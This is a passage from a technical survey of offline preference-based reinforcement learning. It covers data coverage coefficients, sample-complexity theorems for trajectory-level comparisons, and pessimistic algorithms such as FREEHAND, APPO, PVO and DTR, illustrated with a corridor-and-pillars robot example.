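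Gao and colleagues make the reward for each step depend on what happens next:

score(A) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ | the next k steps).

The model covers only the rest of the segment, so unlike regret, it does not include the value of what might happen afterwards.

The motivating example for Hindsight Preference Learning is a choice between a safe action with a neutral outcome and a gamble with a 10% chance of a good outcome and a 90% chance of a bad one. In a small preference dataset, three of the four comparisons include a winning gamble. The standard model can fit these labels by giving the gamble a high reward, and in almost half of 500 runs it rated gambling above the safe action. Hindsight Preference Learning first learns separate rewards for gambling and winning and for gambling and losing. It then averages them according to how often each outcome follows a gamble in the much larger set of unlabelled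 recordings. It consistently rated the safe action higher. To estimate these averages in larger tasks, the method trains a network to compress the next k steps into a short code and to predict which codes are likely after each state and action.

With human labels on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, Hindsight Preference Learning scored 71, the standard model 14 and Preference Transformer 11. On a second pen dataset it scored 33, only slightly more than the 31 from imitating the preferred segments, and on one walking dataset it scored 64, below the standard model's 70. These results show that more flexible reward models can produce better policies. They are only indirect evidence about how people judge, because a model can improve training without describing the labeller correctly.

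### Pairs too similar to compare

When neither segment looks better, the tie can enter the Bradley–Terry loss as half a vote for each segment, which pushes their scores together. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the likelihood unchanged and skips tied pairs when fitting the reward, but uses them to choose better questions.

CLARIFY trains a network that represents each segment as a point. Training moves two points apart when people could tell the segments apart, and closer together when they could not. It also groups preferred segments together, which helps prevent all the points from collapsing into one. The algorithm then favours new pairs whose distance suggests that a person will be able to choose between them.

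Most tests used scripted labels, with a rule that skipped any pair whose partial returns were close. On a dial-turning task, 76% of the pairs CLARIFY chose received a clear label, compared with 32% for OPRL, which chooses pairs its reward models disagree about. Reward models probably disagree most often about segments of similar quality, which are also hard for people to compare. On that task, CLARIFY's policies succeeded 78% of the time and OPRL's 57%. On a peg-insertion task, the success rates were only 24% and 22%, and OPRL did slightly better than CLARIFY when the rule skipped more pairs.

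In a small test with people, each method received 100 labels in each of three runs on a simulated walking task. CLARIFY's policies averaged a return of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. People could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions, and their answers agreed with the true reward 87% of the time. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. However, choosing only the pairs that seemed easiest to answer lowered success on the dial task from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too much alike.

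## When the data do not cover what the policy will do

An algorithm that interprets people's answers correctly still learns only from recorded behaviour. As training changes the policy, the policy may reach situations and take actions that the data do not cover. Because of this distribution shift, the learned score can be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour, and the policy can drift into states where the data give no evidence about what to do.

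### Two errors in one corridor

Suppose a robot walks along a corridor with a row of pillars down the middle. In every recording it stays within half a metre of the pillars, and people preferred the recordings in which it left more room. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives wider paths a higher score. The data do not show where this trend ends, so the model may give its highest score to a path along the wall, where loose cables lie on the floor. If it does, a policy trained on that score will walk into the cables.

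Now suppose the reward model scores every path correctly, including the one along the wall. The policy chooses paths near the pillars, but at each pillar it has a 5% chance of drifting to the wall because its motor commands are slightly off. No recording starts at the wall, so the data contain no evidence about how to get back. Over 20 pillars, the chance of drifting at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

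More labels can correct only the mistaken score, as in the bound of Pace and colleagues, and here a person would first need a clip of the robot at the wall. Correcting the drift requires recordings of the robot recovering. The two errors also make each other worse, because a mistaken score draws the policy away from the recordings, and the reward model then scores behaviour that nobody has compared.

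Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a similar bound in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its term for errors about preferences depends on how well the recordings cover the target policy's whole trajectories, while its term for errors about the environment depends only on how well they cover the policy's individual steps. Much of the later theory is about whether learning from preferences requires coverage of whole trajectories, which is the stronger condition.

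### Measuring coverage

A concentrability coefficient measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often a target policy does something and how often the recordings contain it. The per-step coefficient is

C_step = max over h, s, a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where d_h(s, a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) is the same probability in the recordings. The trajectory coefficient compares complete trajectories τ:

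C_traj = max over τ of d(τ) / μ(τ).

A coefficient of 1 means the recordings match the target policy exactly. If the target policy does something the recordings never contain, the coefficient is infinite.

Suppose the recorded robot tossed a coin at each pillar to choose a side, and the target policy always passes on the left. The robot returns to the centre line after each pillar, so its state at the next one does not depend on its earlier choices. At each pillar, the target policy is twice as likely as the recorded robot to go left, so the per-step coefficient is 2. The recorded robot passes all 20 pillars on the left with probability (1/2)²⁰, so the trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. In 1,000 recordings, about 500 pass any given pillar on the left, but the chance that at least one passes all 20 on the left is about 0.1%.

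The per-step coefficient is never larger than the trajectory coefficient, because the probability of a step is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that contain it. The difference can be even greater than in the corridor. Zhan and colleagues construct a task in which the per-step coefficient is finite but the trajectory coefficient is infinite.

When the recordings include a reward for every step, per-step coverage is enough. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the per-step coverage coefficient, and if that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. With a reward for every pass, a learner in the corridor can work out the better side of each pillar separately, without seeing a perfect walk. A comparison between two complete walks gives no separate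 information about each pillar, so researchers expected preference learning to need trajectory coverage.

### Covering one good policy or all of them

Both coefficients depend on the target policy. Single-policy coverage means the recordings cover one particular policy, usually an optimal one, while all-policy coverage means they cover every policy the algorithm might choose.

Suppose every recording passes every pillar on the left, and people prefer the left. The recordings cover the optimal policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1. But they contain no information about passing on the right, so a reward model may overrate it, and an algorithm that maximises the learned reward will then send the robot there. Such an algorithm needs all-policy coverage. A pessimistic algorithm, which chooses policies with high value even under the least favourable reward consistent with the labels, can work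 with only single-policy coverage.

In this corridor, coin tosses cover every policy with a per-step coefficient of 2, but the corridor is an unusually easy case. If every sequence of 20 two-way choices ended in a different place, there would be over a million possible final places, and for any dataset some policy would have a per-step coefficient of at least a million. In large tasks, guarantees that need only one covered policy are therefore much more useful than guarantees that need every policy covered.

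Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for comparisons. If the algorithm knows the environment's transitions, then with high probability the learned policy's shortfall from any target policy is at most

constant × C_r × κ × √(complexity of the reward class / N),

where N is the number of comparisons and κ depends on the preference model. C_r is a more refined measure of coverage. It considers every candidate reward and asks how wrong that reward can be about the target policy, relative to its typical error on the recorded pairs. With a suitable reference point, C_r² is never larger than the trajectory coefficient, and it can be much smaller.

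In the corridor with coin tosses, C_r² is about half a million if a candidate reward can be any function of the whole walk, but only 10 if the reward is known to be a sum of 20 separate amounts, one for each pillar. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to C_r², so knowing that the reward is a sum greatly reduces that number.

By the same theorem, if the target policy is the recorded behaviour and also serves as the reference point, C_r is 0, so the learned policy should do at least as well as the recordings do on average. This guarantee is modest, since copying the recordings would achieve about the same.

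### Two pillars and an uninformative dataset

Zhan and colleagues also show that a finite per-step coefficient is not enough in their setting, even when the reward is a sum over steps. Their proof can be illustrated by a corridor with two pillars. In half the recordings, the path goes left of the first pillar and right of the second, and in the other half it does the reverse. People prefer either the left side of both pillars or the right side of both, and each pass on the preferred side earns a reward of 1.

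| Route | Return if people prefer left | Return if people prefer right | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 | Half |
| Right, then left | 1 | 1 | Half |
| Left both times | 2 | 0 | None |
| Right both times | 0 | 2 | None |

Every recorded walk has a return of 1 under both rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison is then a coin toss, so people's preferred side cannot be learned from any number of labels. An optimal policy for either reward would earn 2 under that reward, but any policy's expected returns under the two rewards add up to 2, so any algorithm loses at least 1 under one of them. The per-step coefficient is only 2, because half the recordings pass each pillar on the left, but the trajectory coefficient is infinite.

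If each pass had its own reward, a single recording would have settled the question. Zhan and colleagues conclude that feedback on whole trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than feedback on individual steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this result to describe trajectory coverage as essential and offline preference learning as strictly harder than ordinary offline learning.

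Zhan and colleagues prove another lower bound, in which the unavoidable error grows with the trajectory coefficient. But the per-step and trajectory coefficients are equal in the examples used for that proof, so the bound is not evidence that one matters more than the other. The argument against per-step coverage comes from examples like the one with two pillars.

### Why per-step coverage can be enough

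*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that per-step coverage is enough, with the amount of data needed growing only polynomially with the horizon H. Its central result, the change-of-measure lemma, shows that under this coverage, a reward model that predicts the total reward of recorded trajectories well must also do so for trajectories from a different policy.

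Let f(s, a) be the model's error at one step and f(τ) the sum of its errors along a trajectory. The lemma states that

average of f(τ)² under the new policy ≤ constant × H³ × C_step × average of f(τ)² in the recordings.

A model's errors can cancel within a recorded walk. It might overrate the first half of one walk by 5 and underrate the second half by 5, with the reverse errors on another walk. Both totals would be right, but a new policy that combined the two overrated halves would look 10 points better than it is.

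The proof rules this out with the Markov property. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current state alone, without regard to how it got there. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pick a state that the recordings visit often, and split each trajectory through it into a prefix before the state and a suffix from the state onwards. Since the policy ignores the past, every kind of prefix occurs together with every kind of suffix.
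2. Suppose some prefixes have a total error of +5 and others −5. A suffix can cancel one of these errors but not both, so some recorded trajectories would have a large total error. If the model fits the recordings well, nearly all prefixes into the state must therefore have about the same error, c(s), and nearly all suffixes must have an error of about −c(s).
3. Now consider a step from state s to state s′. The prefix error changes from c(s) to c(s′), so the error of that step must be about c(s′) − c(s).
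4. Add up these step errors along any trajectory, including one that nobody recorded. The terms for the states in the middle cancel, and the total is close to 0.
5. The argument fails at states where the errors do vary, but a good fit means that the recordings rarely visit them. The new policy visits them at most C_step times as often.

The reward model can therefore be wrong at every step and still rank policies correctly. The errors cancel for the same reason that the values of intermediate states cancel in the formula for regret.

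Comparisons give an algorithm information only about differences between returns. Jia and colleagues assume that both trajectories in a pair are drawn independently from the same Markov policy. The mean squared error of the predicted difference is then twice the variance of f(τ), the error in the predicted return of trajectory τ. A good fit therefore means that this error is nearly constant, and shifting every return by the same amount does not change which policy is best.

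The first step of this argument fails in the two-pillar example because no Markov policy could have produced the recordings. The robot is in the same state at the second pillar whichever way it passed the first, yet it always chooses the opposite side. This is what separates the two results, since both trajectories in each pair come from the same distribution in either case. If the robot tossed a coin at each pillar instead, a quarter of the walks would go left both times and a quarter would go right both times. Comparing those walks would reveal the preferred side, even though the per-step coefficient would still be 2.

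### How large the polynomial cost is

A bound that grows polynomially with task length is eventually smaller than one that grows exponentially, but it can be larger for short tasks. Jia and colleagues prove the lemma with a constant of 7,425. In the 20-pillar corridor with coin tosses, the lemma's bound on how much the squared error can grow is 7,425 × 20³ × 2, or about 119 million, while the trajectory coefficient gives a bound of about one million. The lemma's bound is smaller only when the corridor has at least 29 pillars.

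Later work sharply reduced this factor. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and improved the bound's dependence on the horizon. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a version in which the square of the new policy's average error is at most H × C_step times the average squared error in the recordings. For the corridor, H × C_step is 40.

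A short calculation shows why the factor can be so small. If we treat the reward model's error f as a reward, we can compute the recording policy's value and advantage functions for it. The total error of a recorded trajectory is then the sum of the value at the start, the advantages of the actions taken, and the randomness of the transitions. Under a Markov policy these contributions are uncorrelated from step to step, so the average squared total error is the sum of their average squares. If the total error is small, the advantages must be small too. The new policy's average error is the same starting value plus the average advantages of its own actions, and per-step coverage limits how large those advantages can be. This gives a factor of (H + 1) × C_step.

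In the two-pillar recordings, the contributions are correlated. Let f be the difference between the two possible rewards, which is +1 for passing on the left and −1 for passing on the right. Each recorded walk has one advantage of +1 and one of −1, so the total is always 0 even though neither is small.

Jia and colleagues' main guarantee for comparisons requires all-policy coverage, because the reward model is fixed before the algorithm chooses a policy. Ren and Xie need per-step coverage of only one good policy, because their pessimistic algorithm fits the reward and the value function together. This is the least demanding coverage condition in the three papers, but it requires strong assumptions about the models. The candidate rewards must include the true one. A one-step update of any candidate value function, under any candidate reward, must also be close to a value function the algorithm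 can represent, which is hard to check for a neural network.

### Recordings from several sources

A single fixed controller that reacts only to the current state satisfies the Markov assumption. Real datasets often violate it, because a human operator may remember what happened earlier and many datasets combine the behaviour of several policies. Combining policies can be enough to break the assumption. For example, the two-pillar recordings could come from two robots, one that always goes left and then right and another that always goes right and then left. Each robot follows a Markov policy, but the combined dataset does not look like one that a single Markov policy would produce.

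Part of the guarantee still holds after pooling. If the reward model fits the whole dataset well, it must also fit the trajectories from each large source fairly well, so the lemma applies to that source separately. Suppose a competent program supplied 5% of the trajectories, as in the robot-arm datasets used to test OPRIDE, and those trajectories alone cover the target policy. The bound on the squared error is then 20 times larger but remains valid. The guarantee no longer applies to policies that need a prefix from one source and a suffix from another, the kind of stitching that makes old recordings valuable.

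This is consistent with the successful stitching experiments of Shin and colleagues, in which people compared short segments. A comparison between two clips that each showed one pillar would give direct evidence about the preferred side. The theorems here cover comparisons of complete trajectories, so they can understate what is learnable from datasets of short segments. The counterexample also requires the rewards to cancel exactly. When a dataset violates the Markov assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, but learning may still work.

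### When the state contains the whole history

Including the past in the state satisfies the theorem's assumption that the recorded behaviour is Markov, but it makes the coverage condition impossible to meet. At the second of the two pillars, the state would record which side the robot took at the first, so the robot's choice would depend only on the state. But the robot never goes left at both pillars in the recordings, so the per-step coefficient for going left both times is infinite.

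In the 20-pillar corridor with coin tosses, a robot that remembers all its choices reaches the last pillar in one of 2¹⁹ possible states. Each state and final action together identify one complete walk, so the per-step coefficient at the last step equals the trajectory coefficient, which is over a million. If the robot remembers only its last three choices, the per-step coefficient is 16. A policy whose state contains a long history is therefore harder to cover than one that needs only its current position.

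Text is the extreme case because two different beginnings never lead to the same state. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Yuan and colleagues define its state as the prompt plus every token so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that per-step coverage then essentially becomes trajectory coverage. If a target policy is 1.1 times as likely as the recorded one to choose each token of a particular 200-token answer, it is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely to produce the whole answer. Jia and colleagues expect their result to help more in tasks such as robotics, where many routes can lead to the same state.

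They also extend it to direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model. This version assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. It also limits the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that a candidate policy and the reference policy assign to any trajectory. It therefore still needs a condition on whole trajectories, although the final bound depends on per-step coverage.

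### The cost of one label per trajectory

Good coverage does not make trajectory labels as informative as step labels. Ren and Xie measure the difference in a setting where each step earns between 0 and 1. Each recorded trajectory has a single numerical label between 0 and H that equals the return on average. Their algorithm needs a number of trajectories that grows as

H⁴ × C_step / ε²

to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

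Ren and Xie also prove that every algorithm needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in some tasks with good coverage. These tasks resemble the corridor, with one state per step, two actions, deterministic outcomes and a per-step coefficient of at most 2. An earlier lower bound for data with a reward at every step grows as H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one label, since there is almost nothing else to learn in these tasks.

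If the tolerated loss ε stays fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of trajectories by 16. A fixed ε may be too strict, because a longer task also has a larger maximum return. If ε is instead a fixed percentage of that maximum, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of trajectories by four.

For comparisons, Ren and Xie replace the loss for numerical labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. The bound keeps the same leading dependence on the horizon and coverage, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. These constants describe the model over returns from 0 to H, so they can also depend on the horizon. Ren and Xie prove the matching lower bound only for numerical labels.

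Zhan and colleagues show how serious this can be with a factor κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible differences in return. Where this function is nearly flat, a change in the difference in return hardly changes people's answers.

| Largest difference in return | Chance that a person picks the worse trajectory | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 |
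| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

The number of labels in the bound grows with κ², so increasing the largest difference in return from 2 to 10 multiplies the number of labels by about five million. A person picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons when two returns differ by 10, and about once in 60,000 when they differ by 11. A dataset of ordinary size would probably contain no such mistakes, so it could not show whether the difference was 10 or 11.

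Jia and colleagues' bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns, which they consider inherent to the Bradley–Terry model rather than a weakness of their proof. Still, these bounds assume the flattest part of the model's preference curve, where returns differ most. Comparisons between trajectories with similar returns are more informative under the model, although people find them hard to judge. Short segments also tend to have a smaller range of returns than complete trajectories.

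Zhan and colleagues analyse another way to avoid the problem, in which people compare two actions in the same state. They assume people judge each action by its long-run value if optimal behaviour follows, much as in the regret model. The exponential factor then depends on the range of advantages rather than returns. If each pass on the preferred side of a pillar earns 1, returns in the 20-pillar corridor can differ by 20, so κ is about 485 million. Advantages differ by at most 1, which reduces κ to about 5.

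Action comparisons also need less coverage. The recordings must include the states that the optimal policy visits, and the compared actions must include its choices there and the alternatives. If the best action always wins by a fixed margin, the number of labels grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, ordinary recordings rarely contain two different actions from exactly the same state, and the person comparing the actions must know what the optimal policy would do next.

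Collecting new rollouts would not remove every disadvantage of trajectory labels. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that collect their own data but receive only one label per trajectory. They prove that learning is efficient when some distribution of data could cover all policies well, and extend the result to comparisons. But they also construct a two-step task in which the algorithm knows the transitions and the reward has d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² rollouts are enough for this task if the algorithm sees the reward at each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total.

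### When every step must succeed

The positive results above assume that a trajectory's return is the sum of its step rewards. Many tasks are stricter and fail if any step fails, such as writing a valid proof or assembling parts that must all fit. Ren and Xie model such tasks with a reward of 0 or 1 at each step and an outcome equal to the product of the rewards. They prove that any offline algorithm may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when transitions are deterministic and the per-step coefficient is at most 2.

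Suppose each of the 20 pillars has one correct side, and the recorded robot chooses a side by coin toss each time. Only about one walk in a million passes every pillar correctly. All the others get the same label, whether they contain one mistake or 20. In Ren and Xie's hard tasks, reducing the expected loss below 1/8 requires at least 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) trajectories when H is 20, and each extra step doubles this minimum.

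The same recordings could instead be labelled with the number of pillars passed correctly. Taking the correct side at the first pillar then raises the average label by 1, while the other 19 choices add random variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A few hundred recordings are enough to detect the difference. Both cases use the same recordings, so they have the same coverage and differ only in the information the labels contain.

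Ren and Xie also describe tasks between these extremes, using two coefficients. The first measures how much the outcome hides differences between step rewards, and the second measures how much of those differences is lost when the algorithm computes values backwards from the end. If both are moderate and the outcome has a suitable step-by-step structure, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially. When every step must succeed, the outcome hides almost all of the differences, because a change at one pillar affects the label only if the robot passes the other 19 correctly.

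Comparisons based only on final success have the same problem, since two failed attempts always tie. But a person watching two failures will often prefer the one that got further, and this preference contains information about the individual steps. For a long task that rarely succeeds, asking which attempt made more progress should produce much more useful labels than asking which one succeeded.

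## Fitting a reward and planning cautiously

Most offline methods, including OPRL from Shin and colleagues, first fit a reward model to the preference labels. They then use it to score every recorded step, including steps nobody has compared, and run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the scores as true rewards.

The first stage, fitting a reward to 1,000 labels, took less than a minute in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026), while learning values and a policy took over two hours. But the labels covered little of the data. Each one compared two segments of 25 steps, so 1,000 labels covered at most 50,000 of the 2.4 million steps in the largest dataset. The reward model had to extrapolate to about 98% of that dataset.

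### Avoiding trust in unseen actions

The offline algorithm usually learns an action-value function Q by bootstrapping, which means training an estimate towards a target that contains the same estimate at the next step. In ordinary Q-learning the target is

r(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where s′ is the next state. The maximum includes actions that no recording contains, so it tends to pick out whichever action the network overrates most.

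Suppose the recordings contain two actions in some state, worth 4 and 6. Ten other actions are possible, each worth 5, but the network's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of those ten estimates averages about 8.1, although no action is worth more than 6. Online training would try the overrated action and correct the estimate. Offline, the error remains, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

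Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never evaluating an unrecorded action. It trains a separate value function V(s) on the recorded actions, using a squared error weighted by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where Q is below. If the two recorded actions in the example are equally common, the best fit is V = 4 + 2τ. With τ = 0.5, this is the average, 5. With τ = 0.7, the setting Kang and Oh use, it is 5.4, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 6, the value of the best recorded action. IQL then trains Q towards r + γV(s′). Finally, it trains the policy to copy recorded actions with weights of exp(β(Q − V)), much as advantage-weighted regression does.

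Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does evaluate unrecorded actions but penalises high values for them. Its usual version adds this term to the loss:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action).

If a recorded action has a value of 6 and the only alternative, an unrecorded action, has a value of 8, the term is about 2.1. Reducing the term pushes the 8 down and the 6 up. If the unrecorded action had a value of 5, the push would be less than a third as strong.

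Both algorithms guard against errors in the values of unseen actions, but they take the rewards as given. If the reward model assigns too high a reward to something in the recordings, IQL and CQL will train the policy to pursue it.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy improves its score under the learned reward while its true return stagnates or falls. *OPRIDE* lists it as one reason preference learning needs so many labels. It can happen even when the whole task is a single decision.

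Suppose a robot can take one of three actions, A, B or C, and people have compared B and C with A. The rewards below are relative to A's, so A's reward is 0.

| Action | Comparisons with A | Wins against A | Fitted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 292 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1.61 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward here is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. People like C no better than A, but C won five of its six comparisons by luck. A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time, so this is not a rare result. A planner that maximises the fitted reward chooses C and gets 1 less true reward than it would from B.

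More options make this worse. With 20 actions like C, each compared with A six times, the chance that at least one wins five or more is about 90%. Maximising the fitted reward then tends to pick an action whose reward is overestimated by chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same failure when the data contain rewards instead of comparisons. An algorithm can choose a poor action because that action happened to do well in a few samples, even if the data contain plenty of evidence for a good one.

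### Planning against the least favourable reward

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, replaces the single fitted reward with a set of plausible ones. It keeps every candidate reward under which the log-likelihood of the labels is within ζ of the best fit. It then chooses the policy

π = argmax over π of [ min over plausible r of ( J(π, r) − J(recordings, r) ) ],

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected return under reward r and J(recordings, r) is the average return of the recorded trajectories. For each policy, the inner step finds the plausible reward under which the policy compares worst with the recordings. The outer step chooses the policy whose worst case is best.

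With ζ = 2, a plausible reward makes the labels at most e² (about 7.4) times less probable than the best fit does. Relative to A, the lowest plausible reward is 0.77 for B and −0.25 for C. C's reward could be much further below its best-fit value than B's, because C has only six comparisons and B has 400. An algorithm that judges actions by their lowest plausible reward and must pick one therefore picks B.

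The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between returns. The labels can show that B is probably better than A, but they don't limit how bad both might be. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recordings as the reference, which also gives their guarantee that the learned policy does at least as well as the recordings.

If C's fitted reward of 1.61 were right, the cautious choice, B, would lose about 0.6. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this caution with online learning, where algorithms deliberately overrate uncertain actions so that the policy will try them and collect the missing data. An offline algorithm can't collect those data before deployment, so an optimistic mistake becomes part of the policy.

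The three-action problem is easy because we can work out each worst case separately. In a long task, every policy has a different worst-case reward, and the algorithm must repeatedly find that reward as it searches over all policies. If the reward is a neural network, we can test whether a given network belongs to the plausible set, but we have no formula for the worst-case network in that set. If the transitions are also unknown, the algorithm must search for the worst-case transition model as well. Zhan and colleagues call this step computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the strict limit on the likelihood with a penalty.

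### Replacing the limit with a penalty

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* works out what such a penalty does. This 2024 paper, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, considers a reward that minimises

J(π, r) + (1/α) × (loss of r on the labels),

so that a less favourable reward must pay for fitting the labels badly. It shows that this gives the same worst case as a strict limit, but with a limit that depends on the policy.

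In the three-action example with 1/α = 0.42, the least favourable reward for C is −0.26, almost the same as before, but for B it is 0.96 instead of 0.77. Under the penalty, the log-likelihood falls by about 2 for C and only 0.04 for B. The choice is still B, and a computer can find it with the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* builds a full algorithm, APPO, on a similar idea. APPO treats learning as a game between a policy and a reward. Policy updates increase the policy's advantage over the recordings, and reward updates reduce it. A penalty keeps the changing reward close to the fitted one. For each pair of recorded trajectories, it calculates the difference in return under both rewards and measures how far apart the two results are. The pairs need no labels, because the fitted reward supplies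 the difference.

Calculating the policy's advantage would normally require new rollouts. APPO avoids them by changing the action-value function Q instead of the reward. The two carry the same information, since we can recover the reward from Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The policy's total advantage over the recordings is the sum over steps of the average, at recorded states, of

Q(s, the policy's action) − Q(s, the recorded action).

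Training therefore lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises the values of the recorded actions, much as CQL does. The penalty keeps the implied rewards consistent with the labels.

In theory, APPO and FREEHAND both need coverage of only one good policy, and both need labels in proportion to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. APPO is easier to compute, but in exchange it needs unlabelled trajectories in proportion to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies their number by 16 instead of 4.

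The experiments used eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 scripted labels. On average, APPO succeeded in 55% of attempts and IQL, with the same kind of fitted reward, in 50%, but each did much better than the other on some tasks. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, while IQL almost always failed. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded in 27% of attempts and IQL in 87%. The results show that an algorithm with a guarantee can be practical, but not that its form of caution is generally better than IQL's.

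### Learning values from whole segments

Kang and Oh later addressed the instability of their earlier method, APPO, with Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO). PVO is motivated by the fact that labels on segments give little information about individual steps. IQL nevertheless trains its values to match the fitted reward at every step, including the reward model's arbitrary division of a segment's total among its steps.

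PVO compares totals instead. Any pair of value functions implies a reward for each step, Q(s, a) − γV(s′). For two segments A and B, PVO's value alignment loss is

[ (implied total of A − implied total of B) − (fitted total of A − fitted total of B) ]².

Suppose the fitted rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for segment A and 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 for segment B, so the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. A value function might imply rewards of 0.5 at each step of A, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for B. These differ from the fitted rewards at four of the six steps, and a step-by-step loss would penalise each difference. The value alignment loss is zero because the totals match. Kang and Oh suggest that comparing totals stops an error at one step from growing as bootstrapping passes it to earlier steps.

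PVO is otherwise the same as IQL, including the lopsided error and the weighted copying, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new loss. The table gives average success rates with 500 and 1,000 scripted labels. The replay data come from the training history of online agents, and the mixed data combine expert, partly random and fully random behaviour.

| Method | Replay data | Mixed data |
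|---|---|---|
| PVO | 68% | 71% |
| IQL with a fitted reward | 56% | 63% |
| APPO | 55% | 24% |
| Preference Transformer | 40% | – |
| Inverse preference learning | 27% | – |
| Direct preference-based policy optimisation | 15% | – |

The last two methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Kang and Oh took the scores for these two and Preference Transformer from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them. They reran IQL, trying two settings for how selectively it copies, and it scored 56% on the replay data, compared with 50% in the APPO experiments, which is enough to erase APPO's earlier lead. PVO's lead is larger and appears on both kinds of data. Replacing the step-by-step loss in two other offline algorithms also improved them, which makes it more likely that the change of loss explains PVO's lead.

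PVO is not the best method on every task. With 1,000 labels, it pressed the button behind a wall 48% of the time, compared with 63% for APPO. On another button task, PVO's success rate fell from 57% with 500 labels to 43% with 1,000, though scores on that task varied widely between the five training runs.

PVO's theory makes the opposite trade-off from APPO's, requiring less data but broader coverage. The number of labels and the number of unlabelled trajectories it needs each grow only as 1/ε², but the recordings must cover every policy that could result from a candidate value function. They must do so because the algorithm in the theorem chooses the action with the highest learned value, with no worst-case step. The experiments add caution by having the policy copy recorded actions.

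### Staying close to recorded returns

Copying recorded actions is not always cautious enough, because a policy can combine them in ways that exploit a reward error. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-move task. The recordings show one route from the start through an upper state and another through a lower state. A recording from a different start also passes through the lower state, but ends somewhere better.

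| Route from the start | In the recordings? | True return | Return under the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper state | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Lower state, usual ending | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Lower state, better ending | No | 3 | 4.5 |

The third route joins pieces of two recordings. Every action in it appears in the data, so IQL does not rule it out. But the reward model overrates both of its steps, and the errors add up to 1.5. A method that learns values step by step chooses this route and loses 1, but one that imitates the recorded trajectory with the highest fitted return correctly chooses the upper state.

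Their method, DTR, combines the two approaches. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model trained to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return still to come. Asking it for a high return makes it imitate high-return recordings. DTR also trains a Q function and minimises

imitation loss − λ × (average Q of the policy's actions).

The weight λ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and only later departs from them to seek higher values. DTR also trains several reward models and puts each one's scores on a common scale before averaging them. Without this, the models gave different steps almost the same score, which left the policy little to learn from.

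Tu and colleagues tested DTR with crowdsourced human labels on nine datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline recordings. The datasets come from three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". On a scale where 100 is expert performance, DTR averaged 83. A similar combination of sequence model and Q function scored 78, IQL 73, OPRL 72 and the sequence model alone 67. Holding λ constant lowered DTR's average to 80, as did removing the rescaling. On six harder datasets with a simulated hand, DTR averaged 49 and IQL 38, though the sequence model alone was better at turning a pen.

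The comparison has two weaknesses. Tu and colleagues took the scores for IQL, OPRL and several other baselines from other papers, whose implementations may differ. They also didn't test DTR with a reward unrelated to the labels, and on some of these datasets DTR might do very well even with such a reward.

### When a constant reward does as well

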